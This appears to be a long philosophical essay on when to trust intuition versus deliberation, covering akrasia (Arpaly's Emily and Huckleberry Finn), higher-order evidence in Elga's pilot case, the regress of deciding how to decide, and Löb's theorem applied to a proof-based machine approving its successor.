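Someone choosing a spouse gets much worse training. Most people marry once or twice, and it may take them twenty years to find out how well they chose. By then luck, children and illness have affected the marriage, and they will never know how life with someone else would have gone. A strong feeling on the third date that "this is the one" is therefore weak evidence about the next forty years.

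But people have practised some of the smaller judgements involved since childhood, such as whether someone is listening to them, whether a joke was unkind and whom they feel relaxed with. A woman who has felt tense around her fiancé for two years is drawing on hundreds of evenings with him, and she should take the feeling seriously even if he does well on her list. Her list is no better tested than her feelings, since nobody can practise weighting the qualities of a husband and then check the results. So when intuition doesn't meet the two conditions, deliberation won't necessarily do better. If she doesn't love him, that is also a reason against the marriage in itself, whether or not it predicts how the marriage would go.

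The same distinction applies to Ruth. Her unease is a response to a job she has done for nine years, while the wish to leave that she feels when she pictures herself at sixty depends on an imagined future. The unease is the better evidence, but it is mainly evidence about her current job and doesn't show how much she would like restoring pianos.

### Acting on a feeling while monitoring it

If some feelings deserve trust, a person might reasonably act on one without first turning it into an argument, and perhaps even against her best judgement. The standard example is Huckleberry Finn, whose sympathy keeps him from turning in a runaway slave although he believes he ought to. In 2003 the philosopher Karen Jones offered an account of how someone could do this and still be guided by reason.

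Jones distinguishes between *tracking* reasons and *responding* to them as reasons. A cat that avoids a hot stove tracks a reason, since the heat is a reason to keep away, but it has no concept of a reason. People can also ask whether the things that move them are good reasons. Jones rejects many philosophers' inference that a rational person must therefore act on her own verdict about her reasons. Deliberation and emotion are both ways of tracking reasons, and on some matters emotion may track them better. On Jones's view, a rational person must keep checking how well each is working and be ready to step in when one goes wrong. As long as she does, she may let an emotion guide her even against her judgement.

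Suppose a social worker sometimes feels that a child is in danger when nothing in the child's file is concerning. She writes down each feeling and later records what turned out to be true. If she finds that the feelings are usually right, except when she is tired or dislikes the parents, she can make an extra visit based on the feeling alone, without having to argue herself into it each time. She will also know to wait if the feeling comes at the end of a double shift.

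The obvious objection is that keeping such records and drawing conclusions from them is itself deliberation. If the social worker decides by reflection whether to follow a feeling, and can later decide by reflection to stop, then reflection still has the final authority, much as a manager keeps authority over the decisions she delegates to her staff.

Jones can accept part of this. When a manager lets her staff decide, their decision stands even when she would have decided differently. Similarly, the social worker may visit a family even though, after weighing the file, she thinks the visit unnecessary. Deliberation then loses its priority in that case, even if she can still use it to review the arrangement. Whether deliberation also has final authority depends on what can correct it. Monitoring may begin with a vague sense that something is off rather than with a deliberate review. If such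 a sense can also make the social worker doubt her records or the conclusions she drew from them, her feelings and her deliberation can correct each other, and neither has final authority.

A more practical difficulty is that the social worker can monitor a feeling only if she finds out when it was wrong. Jones's proposal therefore works best where Kahneman and Klein's conditions already hold. The social worker can check how her past judgements turned out, but someone choosing a spouse has few, if any, similar choices to look back on. Mutual checking also fails when the same prejudice affects both feeling and reasoning. If both make the social worker suspicious of poor families, she can't detect the prejudice by checking one against the other.

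### Why people prefer intuition for personal choices

In 1838 Charles Darwin divided a page into reasons to marry and reasons not to, much as Franklin had advised Priestley. His reasons for marrying included the charms of music and female chit-chat, and his reasons against included having less money for books. In *Deciding to be Authentic*, Oktar and Lombrozo use Darwin's list to ask why many people find this a strange way to decide on a marriage but would approve of it for choosing investments. They ran five experiments to find out.

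The first had 654 participants, each of whom imagined one of twelve kinds of decision. In the version about romance, you meet Alex and Taylor at a café and feel strongly that only Alex is a good fit. You then spend an afternoon with a relationship counsellor listing and weighting what matters to you in a partner, and Alex scores 35% to Taylor's 65%. Participants' views on how much people should rely on intuition varied considerably with the kind of decision. The effort of deliberating couldn't explain this variation, because in every story the person had already deliberated. On the whole, participants said they relied on intuition more than they should and on deliberation less than they should.

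Oktar and Lombrozo suspected that people favour intuition when they want a choice to be authentic, an expression of who someone really is. In the second experiment, participants judged a woman who had followed either her gut or her list. They thought following her gut was more authentic for choices about romance and music, but the difference was much smaller for investments and medical treatment. They also saw a gut choice as a sign of greater commitment, but about equally for every kind of decision, so commitment doesn't explain why people treat love and investments differently.

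Participants may have thought that gut feelings are more accurate about love, so the third experiment made each woman's gut and list agree and varied only which one she acted on. People still judged the woman who went with her gut to be more authentic in choosing a partner, but not in choosing an investment. Even for romance, they wanted a good deal of both intuition and deliberation, rating reliance on them at 4.8 and 4.5 on a seven-point scale. For investment, the ratings were 3.0 and 6.0.

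The last two experiments tested whether a concern for authenticity *causes* the preference. Some participants read that a man thought it extremely important for a decision to reflect his true self, and others read that he thought it didn't matter at all. When the story didn't say what the decision was about, the first group rated intuition 1.4 points higher than the second on a seven-point scale, expert advice 1.5 points lower and AI advice 1.7 points lower. The two groups rated deliberation almost the same. When the story specified a decision about romance, charity or investment, authenticity still raised the ratings for intuition, but only slightly, and the kind of decision affected them much more.

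The participants were Americans recruited online who responded to brief stories, and nobody followed real couples or investors to see how their choices turned out. The experiments are evidence of how people think others should decide, but people can approve of a method that works badly. Oktar and Lombrozo suggest that some people avoid deliberating because they think it inappropriate, even when they know how to do it well.

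Authenticity might still matter to a person's interests. If Ruth wants her working life to express who she is, a desire-fulfilment theory implies that a choice that does so is better for her in that respect, and she might accept a somewhat greater risk of money worries to get it. She would still need some reason to think her unease expresses who she is better than her list, which includes her evenings with her children.

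## Acting rationally against one's own best judgement

Suppose Ruth resigns from the water company while her best judgement is still that she should stay. Philosophers call acting against one's own best judgement *akrasia*, and most have thought it always irrational, even when it turns out well.

### The enkratic requirement

A more ordinary example comes from the blog post *acting rationally* (2019). A student has an essay due that night and knows that a final edit always improves his essays. He decides to stay in and edit, but a friend rings and he goes to the cinema. He still thinks he should be at his desk, and hasn't concluded that the film is worth a lower mark.

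Choosing something that is worse in one respect is normal, since nearly every option has some drawback. But a judgement about what is best all things considered has already taken the drawbacks into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes freely acting against such a judgement as puzzling. We may even doubt that the person really holds the judgement, and suspect that he only thinks most people would make it.

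The student breaks the *enkratic requirement*, the rule that a rational person intends to do what they believe they ought to do. The philosopher John Broome's full version, which Hrishikesh Joshi quotes in a paper on akrasia, applies only if the person also believes that whether they do it depends on whether they intend to. If a woman believes she ought to be asleep by midnight but knows that intending to sleep won't help, she doesn't break the rule by not intending it.

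The requirement applies even when the judgement is wrong. Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, uses the example of Bernard, who asks for a gin and tonic and receives a glass that looks and smells like one. He reasonably concludes he ought to drink it, but the glass contains petrol. If he left it untouched for no reason, while still believing he ought to drink it, he would be doing what the facts favour, but something would still have gone wrong in his mind, because his intentions wouldn't match his own view of what he should do.

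Philosophers disagree about exactly what the requirement demands. Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and ‘rational’ akrasia*, sets out two readings.

- **Narrow:** if you believe that you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend to do it.
- **Wide:** rationality requires you not to combine believing that you ought to do something with failing to intend it.

Suppose a man foolishly concludes that he ought to bet his house on a horse. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to intend to bet. Broome thinks a foolish judgement can't create an obligation to follow it, so he prefers the wide reading, on which the man can meet the requirement by changing his mind.

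### Emily and Sam

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argued in a 2000 paper, and again in her book *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), that people are sometimes more rational when they act against their best judgement than when they follow it.

1. How rational an action is depends on everything the person believes and wants.
2. A best judgement is only one of the person's beliefs, a belief about what all the rest support.
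3. People can form that belief badly, by ignoring things they know or by reasoning poorly.
4. The things they ignored may still influence what they do.
5. An action that responds to these things may therefore fit the person's beliefs and desires as a whole better than an action that follows the judgement.

Arpaly doesn't claim that someone who acts against her best judgement is perfectly rational. The blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes her as saying that following a best judgement can make someone "significantly irrational", while akrasia would make her "only trivially so". It would be better still to have a sound judgement and act on it.

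One of her examples is Sam, a student who decides that he should become a hermit so that he can study better. Suppose he knows that being alone for long makes him miserable and that he can't work when he is miserable, but he leaves this out of his deliberation. When the time comes, he can't bring himself to give up his friends. If this knowledge is what holds him back, he is more rational in staying with them than he would be in becoming a hermit.

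Emily is taking a doctorate in chemistry and, having thought it over, believes she should finish it. But she has become restless and unmotivated. She is unhappy because her talents lie elsewhere and the programme doesn't suit her interests, but she never considers these facts when she deliberates. One day she leaves on an impulse and thinks herself irrational for doing so. A few years later, in another job, she understands why she was dissatisfied. Arpaly thinks that leaving was more rational than staying would have been.

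A reader of *Rational Akrasia* objected that your best judgement is your best guess, so if you think one option has a 90% chance of winning, it is rational to back it even if it loses. The blogger replied that this confuses two kinds of mistake. Someone who bets on a losing horse may have weighed the evidence well and been unlucky, as Bernard was with his drink. Sam instead misjudged what his own beliefs supported.

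Arpaly also points out that people make this distinction in everyday life, as when they say that a man has some crazy notions but his common sense prevails in practice. An uncle who insists that nobody can be trusted, but leaves his spare key with the neighbours, is more sensible than he would be if he acted on his opinion.

Ruth can't draw much comfort from resembling Emily. Arpaly tells us what caused Emily's dissatisfaction and that it was a good reason to leave, but Ruth knows neither of these things about her unease.

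### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known example in this debate is from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, has run away from his violent father and is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach a free state, Jim talks excitedly about his freedom and his plans to get his wife and children out of slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape wrongs the owner, and he feels so guilty that he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. He meets two armed slave hunters, who ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't get the words out, and says that the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he did wrong out of weakness.

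Jonathan Bennett introduced the episode to philosophers in 1974. He read it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which sympathy fortunately won. Bennett didn't think people should always follow their sympathies, but he thought they should use them to check their principles.

On Arpaly's reading, Huck acted on more than a feeling. While travelling with Jim, he kept noticing things that showed Jim was a person like himself, though he never thought about what they meant. When he lied to the slave hunters, he was responding to Jim's humanity, which is what made it right to protect him. Arpaly therefore thinks Huck deserves moral praise, even though he believed he was doing wrong. The case is also hard to reconcile with Butler's view that conscience has supreme authority, unless Butler could say that a slave-owning society had left Huck without a proper conscience.

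In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) argues that the novel supports neither Bennett nor Arpaly. His main evidence comes from the last chapters, where a family is holding Jim in a cabin until they can find his owner. Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily release him, but Tom wants an escape like those in adventure novels, and Huck goes along with it. They keep Jim in the cabin for three weeks and fill it with rats, snakes and spiders. They also hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, and he damages his teeth on it. Huck is pleased with how well this worked. Tom has known for some time that Jim's owner freed him in her will.

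Huck's sympathy didn't prevent any of this. Even in the earlier episode, when Jim talks of having his children stolen out of slavery, Huck feels sorry for their owner, a man he has never met, and not for the children. Clarke concludes that the same bad morality had shaped Huck's sympathies, so they are a poor check on it.

Clarke also doubts that Huck had recognised Jim as a person with the same moral standing as himself. A good-natured boy who recognised this would hardly join in tormenting Jim, and Huck shows no particular concern for the other slaves he meets. Near the end, Jim gives up his chance of escape to stay with Tom, who has been shot. Huck explains this by deciding that Jim is "white inside", which makes Jim an exception and leaves Huck's belief in black inferiority unchanged.

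After meeting the slave hunters, Huck had decided to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever was handiest. Clarke faults him for this. Huck knew that some people opposed slavery, and abolitionists were active just across the river from his home, but he never asked whether they might be right. Deliberation might not have changed his mind, but without it he had almost no chance of discovering his mistake.

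Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, rejects Bennett's and Arpaly's readings for a different reason. When Twain introduced the episode on a reading tour in 1895, he said that in a moral emergency "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience". Holton thinks Huck already felt his loyalty to Jim as a moral demand and was torn between two such demands. If so, Huck wasn't simply convinced that he was doing wrong. Holton suspects it is hard to find realistic examples of people who act for a moral reason with no idea that they are.

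Arpaly has replied that her argument doesn't depend on reading Twain correctly. This is a fair reply, since she could invent a boy who fits her description. But one of Clarke's objections applies to real people too. Huck may have lied because he saw Jim as a person, or only because he thought Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than most slaves received. Either motive would explain the lie equally well, but on Arpaly's view only the first would earn him praise. Clarke accepts that people can deserve praise for acting against their judgement, but thinks we often won't be able to tell when they do.

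### Whether Emily was just lucky

One objection to Arpaly is that Emily couldn't have explained why she was leaving, so it might be a coincidence that her feelings drove her to do what she had good reason to do. If she had left after deciding that the programme didn't suit her, nobody would doubt that she had acted for that reason.

Arpaly replies that people often act for reasons without deliberating. A tennis player has no time to deliberate about some of her shots, but spectators still call them brilliant and credit her for them. People also change their minds without deliberating, which Arpaly calls *dawning*. In another version of the story, Emily spends three years taking in signs that chemistry doesn't suit her, and then it dawns on her that she should leave.

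These examples show that acting for a reason doesn't require deliberation. They don't settle Emily's original case, because the tennis player has no judgement against her shot, and the second Emily has changed her judgement by the time she leaves. But it needn't have been luck that the original Emily did what she had good reason to do. If her dissatisfaction depended on the poor fit, and would have faded in a programme that suited her, she was responding to a good reason to leave. A student who left because she had slept badly would not have been responding to such a reason, even if she had one.

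The critic can still say that Emily didn't see the poor fit *as* a reason. But a critic who says this grants that the poor fit moved her and that leaving was the right choice, and denies only that she deserves credit for acting rationally.

Safaei designed an example to exclude luck. Jane's emotions always lead her to do what is morally required, though she doesn't know this about herself. A philosophy professor convinces her, with sophisticated arguments, that nobody may ever break a promise. She then meets someone in urgent need whom she can help only by breaking one. She concludes that she ought to keep her promise, but her emotions lead her to help anyway.

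In Safaei's view, Jane responded competently to a good reason, and it was no accident that she did the right thing. But her judgement was also reasonable, because she couldn't have found the flaw in the professor's arguments and had no idea how reliable her emotions were. Safaei concludes that Jane had decisive reason to help but was still irrational to act against her judgement, so rationality must involve more than responding to reasons.

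Arpaly avoids this conclusion because in her cases the judgement is at fault. Joshi agrees with her that someone like Huck makes a mistake in what he believes, not in what he does, but he still counts every akratic person as irrational. On his account, the same evidence determines both what it is rational to believe and what it is rational to intend, so it never supports believing that you ought to do something while not intending to do it.

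If Joshi is right, Jane's case can't arise as Safaei describes it. Either the professor's arguments should have stopped her from helping, or the other person's need should have made her doubt the arguments. Joshi and Safaei disagree about whether someone can be sensitive to a reason when she acts but unable to use it when she reasons. The nurses who sensed infections in newborn babies before they could explain how they knew are some evidence that this happens. But those nurses could learn from experience to trust their alarm, and then use it in their reasoning too.

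Safaei defends the enkratic requirement on the grounds that people generally do well to follow their reasonable judgements and can't tell beforehand which ones will mislead them. That is a good reason for Jane to have the habit of following hers, but a weaker reason to criticise her for breaking it on the one occasion when following it would have left someone without help.

### Why nobody can use this as advice

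Another objection is that Arpaly's view would be useless as advice, because nobody can deliberately follow the rule "act against your best judgement". If Emily had concluded that her judgement was unreliable and that she should therefore leave, leaving would have become her best judgement.

Arpaly agrees, and says that she isn't offering advice. She distinguishes an *account* of rationality, which describes what makes an action rational, from an *instruction manual* for making decisions. Some truths don't work as instructions. People may fall asleep soonest when they aren't trying to, but a person who tries not to try will probably lie awake. So the objection doesn't refute her account, but she concedes that Emily can't use it when she has to choose.

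Hinchman tries to offer practical guidance. If you decide to invite someone you have just met away for the weekend, or to change careers at once, but pull back as you reach for the phone, you may simply be afraid, in which case you should make the call. But you may be pulling back because you don't trust your own judgement on this question. Hinchman thinks you can then reasonably abandon the judgement and deliberate again, even if you haven't found a reason you had overlooked.

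On this view, Arpaly is right that a person's resistance to her own judgement can deserve attention. Hinchman denies only that it is rational to act on the resistance while still holding the judgement. He would say that Emily was incoherent when she left, because she still thought she should stay, and that she could have become coherent by giving up that belief. If Ruth can't bring herself to commit to a long project at the water company, she can reopen the question instead of forcing herself to commit or resigning on an impulse.

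Fear and justified mistrust of your own judgement may feel the same. Hinchman says that what you should do depends on whether your judgement deserves your trust from your own point of view. A timid person of the kind Tanesini describes might find that none of her judgements deserve her trust, and so keep abandoning sound ones.

### Korsgaard and Kornblith on reflection

Emily left before she had endorsed her wish to leave, and philosophers disagree about whether an unendorsed wish could give her a reason to go. Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that it could not. Other animals act on their desires without questioning them, she thinks, but a human being can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. Once someone has asked this, the desire, however strong, gives them a reason only if they can endorse it on reflection. Korsgaard thinks the endorsement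 gives the desire its authority, rather than revealing a reason that was already there.

Hilary Kornblith replied to views of this kind in *On Reflection* (2012). He sees reflection as a psychological process like any other. It has causes, starts from whatever the person already believes and wants, and can go wrong. Requiring it at every level leads to a regress.

1. Suppose that a desire has no authority until the person has reflected on it and endorsed it.
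2. Her endorsement is also a state of her mind, and she can step back from it and question it too.
3. If being open to question deprives the desire of authority, it deprives the endorsement of authority as well, until she endorses that.
4. She can question the second endorsement in the same way, and so on without end.
5. So either nothing ever gains authority, or some states have it without any endorsement, and Korsgaard must explain why the original desire couldn't be one of them.

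Much the same regress threatens any method of reasoning that people may use only after another method has approved it. Korsgaard answers that the questioning ends when a person reaches something she can't coherently reject. She argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value herself as a being who needs reasons, and so must value humanity in general. This argument is controversial, and even if it succeeds, a person who values her humanity could still endorse either staying in a job or leaving it.

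Korsgaard can accept that reflection is fallible and still hold that it has authority, just as a judge's mistaken ruling still binds the parties. But a judge's authority comes from a constitution, not from her own rulings. Kornblith can reasonably ask where reflection gets its authority, since our approving of reflection when we reflect on it isn't enough.

Kornblith also uses experiments like the one with the identical stockings to argue that reflection can make people more confident without making them more accurate. But his argument doesn't show that reflection is useless. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill twice will catch some of her mistakes, although she could get either sum wrong. And if she checks only when something looks odd, she doesn't start an endless series of checks.

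### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Rechecking a calculation helps less when the reasoning of the person checking it may be impaired. In a case that the philosopher Adam Elga made well known, a pilot must decide whether she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport. Suppose she has 400 litres, burns 100 litres an hour and needs three and a half hours to get there. She works out that she will use 350 litres and have 50 to spare. A message then warns her that the air in the cockpit has probably been too thin. People short of oxygen often make mistakes in simple reasoning while feeling clear-headed. She is in fact unaffected and her calculation is correct, but she has no way of knowing this.

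Philosophers call the warning *higher-order evidence*, because it is about how well she has handled her other evidence and not about the fuel. Some philosophers think she should still set her calculation aside and ask how often people in her apparent condition get such sums right. On their view, if they do so 60% of the time, she should be about 60% confident that she can reach the airport.

The case against discounting the calculation is that her figures guarantee the result. If she has 400 litres and needs 350, she has enough, whatever the state of her brain. If she discounts the calculation, she sets aside a proof because of a warning that happens to be misleading.

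But another pilot might receive the same warning, get her calculation wrong, and feel just as sure of it. "Trust the calculation if it is sound" helps neither pilot, because their ability to recognise a sound calculation is in doubt. As with Emily, a correct description of who reasoned well may not be advice that anyone can follow. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's work suggests a way to accommodate both sides. A person who ignores misleading evidence of this kind may still know the answer, but she is unreasonable, because a habit of ignoring such evidence will usually lead to bad results.

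The pilot might try to compromise by remaining sure that she has enough fuel while accepting that her evidence probably doesn't support this. That would be akrasia in belief instead of action. Sophie Horowitz points out that this would be strange, because the pilot would have to think she had reached the truth by luck, through bad reasoning.

Discounting has a weakness too. The pilot has to understand the warning and estimate her own reliability with the same brain that may be short of oxygen. If she is badly affected, she may get these wrong as well.

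She can decide what to do without settling any of this. Landing at a nearer airport might delay her a few hours, while running out of fuel could kill her, so she should land even if she is 95% confident in her sum. She would learn little by going over it again in her head. She would do better to put on an oxygen mask and then redo the sum, or to read the figures over the radio to someone on the ground.

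Ruth has had a much milder warning about her list. If Wilson and Schooler are right that people overvalue reasons that are easy to put into words, she should trust her total somewhat less, even if she can't find a mistake in it. But the warning isn't in itself a reason to leave, just as the pilot's warning isn't evidence that her tank is empty.

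## Whether a reasoner can vouch for its own reasoning

The pilot can ask someone on the ground to check her sum. Ruth could ask her sister whether a list was the right way to decide about her job, but she would then have to judge whether her sister was the right person to ask. Any assessment of a method uses some method, and similarly, people can't defend their faculties without using them. Decision theorists and logicians have studied versions of this problem precise enough for mathematical proof.

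### Deciding how to decide

Suppose a man needs a new washing machine. He could buy the cheapest, take a friend's recommendation or compare reviews, and choosing among these methods is itself a decision. Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asked whether this leads to a regress. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, describes the regress in roughly these steps.

1. People make every decision in some way, by considering certain options and applying some rule to them.
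2. Which options to consider and which rule to apply is a further decision.
3. They have to make that decision in some way too, which raises a third decision, and so on.
4. In daily life, people stop after a step or two.
5. Something must therefore explain why it can be rational to stop there.

Lin answers that people may stop thinking about how to decide once more thought is no longer clearly better than acting. The man might reasonably spend ten minutes finding out which review site is reliable. He shouldn't spend a week comparing ways of rating review sites, because the week is worth more to him than a slightly better washing machine. To stop reasonably, he only needs a sensible view of what his time is worth, and he can have one without having chosen a method for reaching it. That is a reply to a critic who asks how he knows the week is worth more.

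The regress is more troubling when someone wants moral guidance. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Look Before You Leap* calls this version the "Guidance Regress Problem". Suppose a woman is unsure whether eating meat is wrong, and a friend tells her to follow whichever moral view she thinks most likely. She doubts that rule too, so he tells her that people who doubt it should avoid the worst possible mistake. If she thinks eating meat is probably fine but would be a terrible mistake if it were wrong, the first rule allows it and the second forbids it. Her friend then has to say which rule she should follow, and she can doubt that answer as well.

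Some philosophers conclude that at least one norm must apply to everyone, whatever they believe about norms. That would end the regress, but the woman might not be able to tell which norm it was. In that case, she would be no better off than the pilot who is told to trust her calculation if it is sound.

### Lipman's hierarchy

Economists face the regress when they describe people who reason imperfectly. If thinking takes time and effort, a sensible person may settle for a rough choice. But an economist who assumes that this person picks the best possible *method* of choosing is again assuming perfect reasoning, this time about methods. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) proved that the regress can be resolved consistently.

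In an example based on his, a man can take $100 or gamble on a 500-digit number. The gamble pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The number is printed in front of him, so he has all the information he needs, but he can't see what follows from it. He could test the number on a computer, which gives him a third option. He may not know whether his program can handle a number that long, so he could buy a book of algorithms, which gives him a fourth. Each round adds ways of thinking about the choice, and these bring new uncertainties.

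Lipman asked whether the set of options ever becomes complete, meaning that it contains every way of reducing the man's uncertainty about the options in it. He found that rounds one, two, three and so on are not always enough. For example, a plan might start with a calculation from the first round, continue with one from the second, and so on through every round. No numbered round contains the whole plan, because it draws on all of them, so it becomes available only after they are all done. Set theory lets mathematicians continue the sequence with a round that comes after all the numbered ones, then another after that. Lipman proved that a long enough sequence always reaches a complete set.

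The numbered rounds are enough if the man's plans have a maximum number of steps, each step has finitely many possible results, and each step draws on finitely many aspects of his uncertainty. These limits seem to fit anyone with a deadline. Lipman thought a maximum number of steps was artificial when there is no deadline, since there is usually time for one more calculation. His general result still requires a cap on how much a single calculation can reveal, though the cap can be infinite.

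The man doesn't have to think through any of these rounds. The economist uses them to describe all the man's options. Once that description is complete, Lipman assumes that the man takes the option that seems best to him, but accepts that the man may be badly mistaken about what is best. The theorem therefore shows that economists can describe an imperfect reasoner without contradicting themselves, but it doesn't show that anyone stops thinking at the right moment.

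Lipman defends his closing assumption by asking what, apart from whim, could explain why someone would choose an option he thinks is worse. One explanation is desire, as with the student who believed he should edit his essay but went to the cinema because he wanted to see the film.

### Immodest methods

Even if people can stop the regress, they may doubt the method they stopped at. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis considered using a method for forming beliefs to estimate the accuracy of such methods, including itself. He called a method *immodest* if using it yields the estimate that no rival is more accurate.

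Lewis compared a method that fails this test to a consumer magazine that reviews consumer magazines and recommends a competitor. Readers can't trust such a magazine completely, because if all its reviews are right, they should be reading the competitor instead. The rule "always do what your oldest friend tells you" fails in the same way if the friend says, "Make up your own mind."

A method can recommend another method for some purposes without failing the test. Someone who deliberates about how to choose a restaurant may decide that tossing a coin is good enough. She still relies on deliberation to decide when to use the coin.

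Passing the test is much less impressive, as an example with two weather forecasters shows. Ana says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and Ben says 20%. Under a common scoring rule, a forecast's penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with rain counted as 1 and a dry day as 0. Using her own probabilities, Ana expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for herself and 0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.46 for Ben. Ben, using his, expects 0.16 for himself and 0.41 for Ana.

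Each forecaster expects to do much better than the other. Under this scoring rule, whatever probability a forecaster holds, announcing it gives the best expected score as calculated from that same probability, so the result is no evidence about the weather. To find out whom to trust, we would have to compare their forecasts with what happened on a hundred days or so. Similarly, if Ruth listed the reasons for and against making lists, she might well decide in favour, but this would be much weaker evidence than her record of seven good choices in ten.

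### Löb's theorem

Lewis's test is about estimates. Logicians have studied a stricter test, which requires a theory to *prove* that whatever it proves is true. A *theory* here is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements. It is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a theory of arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs.

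Let T be a theory of this kind. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P" only for statements P that it can also prove outright. It would be reassuring if T proved this for every P, but then T would prove every statement.

His proof resembles an old paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it says holds, so the moon is made of cheese. We have shown that *if* the sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese. This is what the sentence says, so it is true, and the moon is made of cheese.

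Löb's argument uses "provable in T" in place of "true". This normally blocks the paradox, because a statement might be provable in T without being true. The paradox returns if T proves that whatever is provable in T is true. In the steps below, "provable" means provable in T.

1. Assume that T proves "if P is provable, then P".
2. Gödel's coding lets us construct a sentence L that says "if L is provable, then P". T proves that L is equivalent to this statement.
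3. Suppose L is provable. Then the equivalent statement, "if L is provable, then P", is provable too.
4. "L is provable" is also provable, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that can be done in T.
5. Combining the statements in steps 3 and 4 gives a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
6. By the assumption in step 1, it follows that if L is provable, then P.
7. But that is what L says. T can reproduce all the reasoning so far, so T proves L.
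8. Since T proves L, it also proves "L is provable".
9. From this and step 6, T proves P.

Now let P be "0 = 1". A consistent theory can't prove that 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" either. That statement amounts to saying that the theory is consistent, so a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

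An inconsistent theory, by contrast, proves every statement, including the claim that all its theorems are true. Both good and bad methods can pass Lewis's test, but only an inconsistent theory can prove its own soundness. If mathematicians found that a theory of arithmetic did so, they would have to abandon it.

### Approving a successor

In a 2013 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that this is a problem for a machine that acts only on what it can prove. Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) explains the problem and proposes a partial solution.

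Suppose a machine may take an action only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. It could build a faster successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. Before switching the successor on, the older machine has to prove that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal. It can prove that the successor will act only after finding a proof that its action works. But to conclude that the action will work, it also needs to know that whatever the theory proves about such actions is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "if the theory proves that this action works, then it works" only if it can already prove that the action works. It would have to do that in advance for every action the successor might choose, which would defeat the purpose of building a better reasoner. If the theory is consistent, the machine can't prove the general statement that whatever the theory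 proves about such actions is true.

The older machine could approve a successor with a weaker theory, because a stronger theory can sometimes prove a weaker one sound. But that successor could approve only a machine with a still weaker theory, so each generation could prove less than the last.

The difficulty arises even when the machine hands over no control. Weaver describes a machine with an assistant that only proves theorems. When the assistant reports a proof, the machine can conclude that the statement is provable but not that it is true. It therefore has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows every line will be correct. The machine can't fully trust itself either. It may have a short proof that a statement is provable, while the proof of the statement itself is too long for any computer to write out.

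The designer could add a rule that lets the machine act on "A is provable" whenever it may act on A. This solves both cases, but not others. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that each number, taken separately, provably has some property, yet be unable to prove that all numbers have it.

### Acting on what is assertible

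Weaver's solution gives the theory a second way to endorse statements. A statement is *assertible* if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. His axioms allow the step from "A" to "A is assertible", but not the general step back from "A is assertible" to "A". With these axioms, the theory can prove that each of its theorems is assertible, and even that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the theory still doesn't prove that its theorems are true.

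Weaver then adds a rule that if A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. The machine can now act on its assistant's report without checking the proof. The rule also handles the cases where the simpler one failed.

One drawback is that the theory has to give up, for statements about assertibility, the logical principle that every statement is either true or false. A more serious drawback is that the machine now acts on statements it can't show to be true. Weaver proves that no false statement of arithmetic is assertible if the theory he started with is sound, but the machine can't prove that the theory is sound.

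Someone outside a machine still has to choose sound axioms for it, because consistency alone is not enough. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, we can add the false axiom "ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. But in Weaver's extended version of the resulting theory, "0 = 1" is assertible, so a machine using that version could take any action that a proof of 0 = 1 would permit.

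A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve than an assistant that only reports proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already constructed endless sequences of machines in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a set level of proving power. Weaver calls these constructions clever but nonstandard. His own, also nonstandard, lowers the required degree of assertibility by one with each generation without ever reaching zero. No ordinary whole number allows this, so he leaves the starting number unspecified and suggests thinking of it as very large. The theory remains consistent because any single proof can mention only finitely many generations. Weaver doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution, and notes that a designer could avoid it by letting the second machine think but not act.

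### Removing a step from the proof

Another way around Löb's theorem is to reject something its proof depends on. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies this to the logics that philosophers and computer scientists use to describe knowledge and belief. In most of these logics, anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, a principle called *positive introspection*. This corresponds to step 4 of the proof, where "L is provable" is itself provable. The logics also assume that whatever a person knows is true. If the person can also reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's argument applies, and it follows that the person knows everything, including contradictions.

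Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection. In one, a person believes something only if her beliefs don't rule out that she knows it. In the other, she believes it only if her evidence doesn't rule that out. Both describe people better than the standard logics, because someone can know the answer in a quiz and still doubt that she knows it. Löb's theorem is not derivable in either logic.

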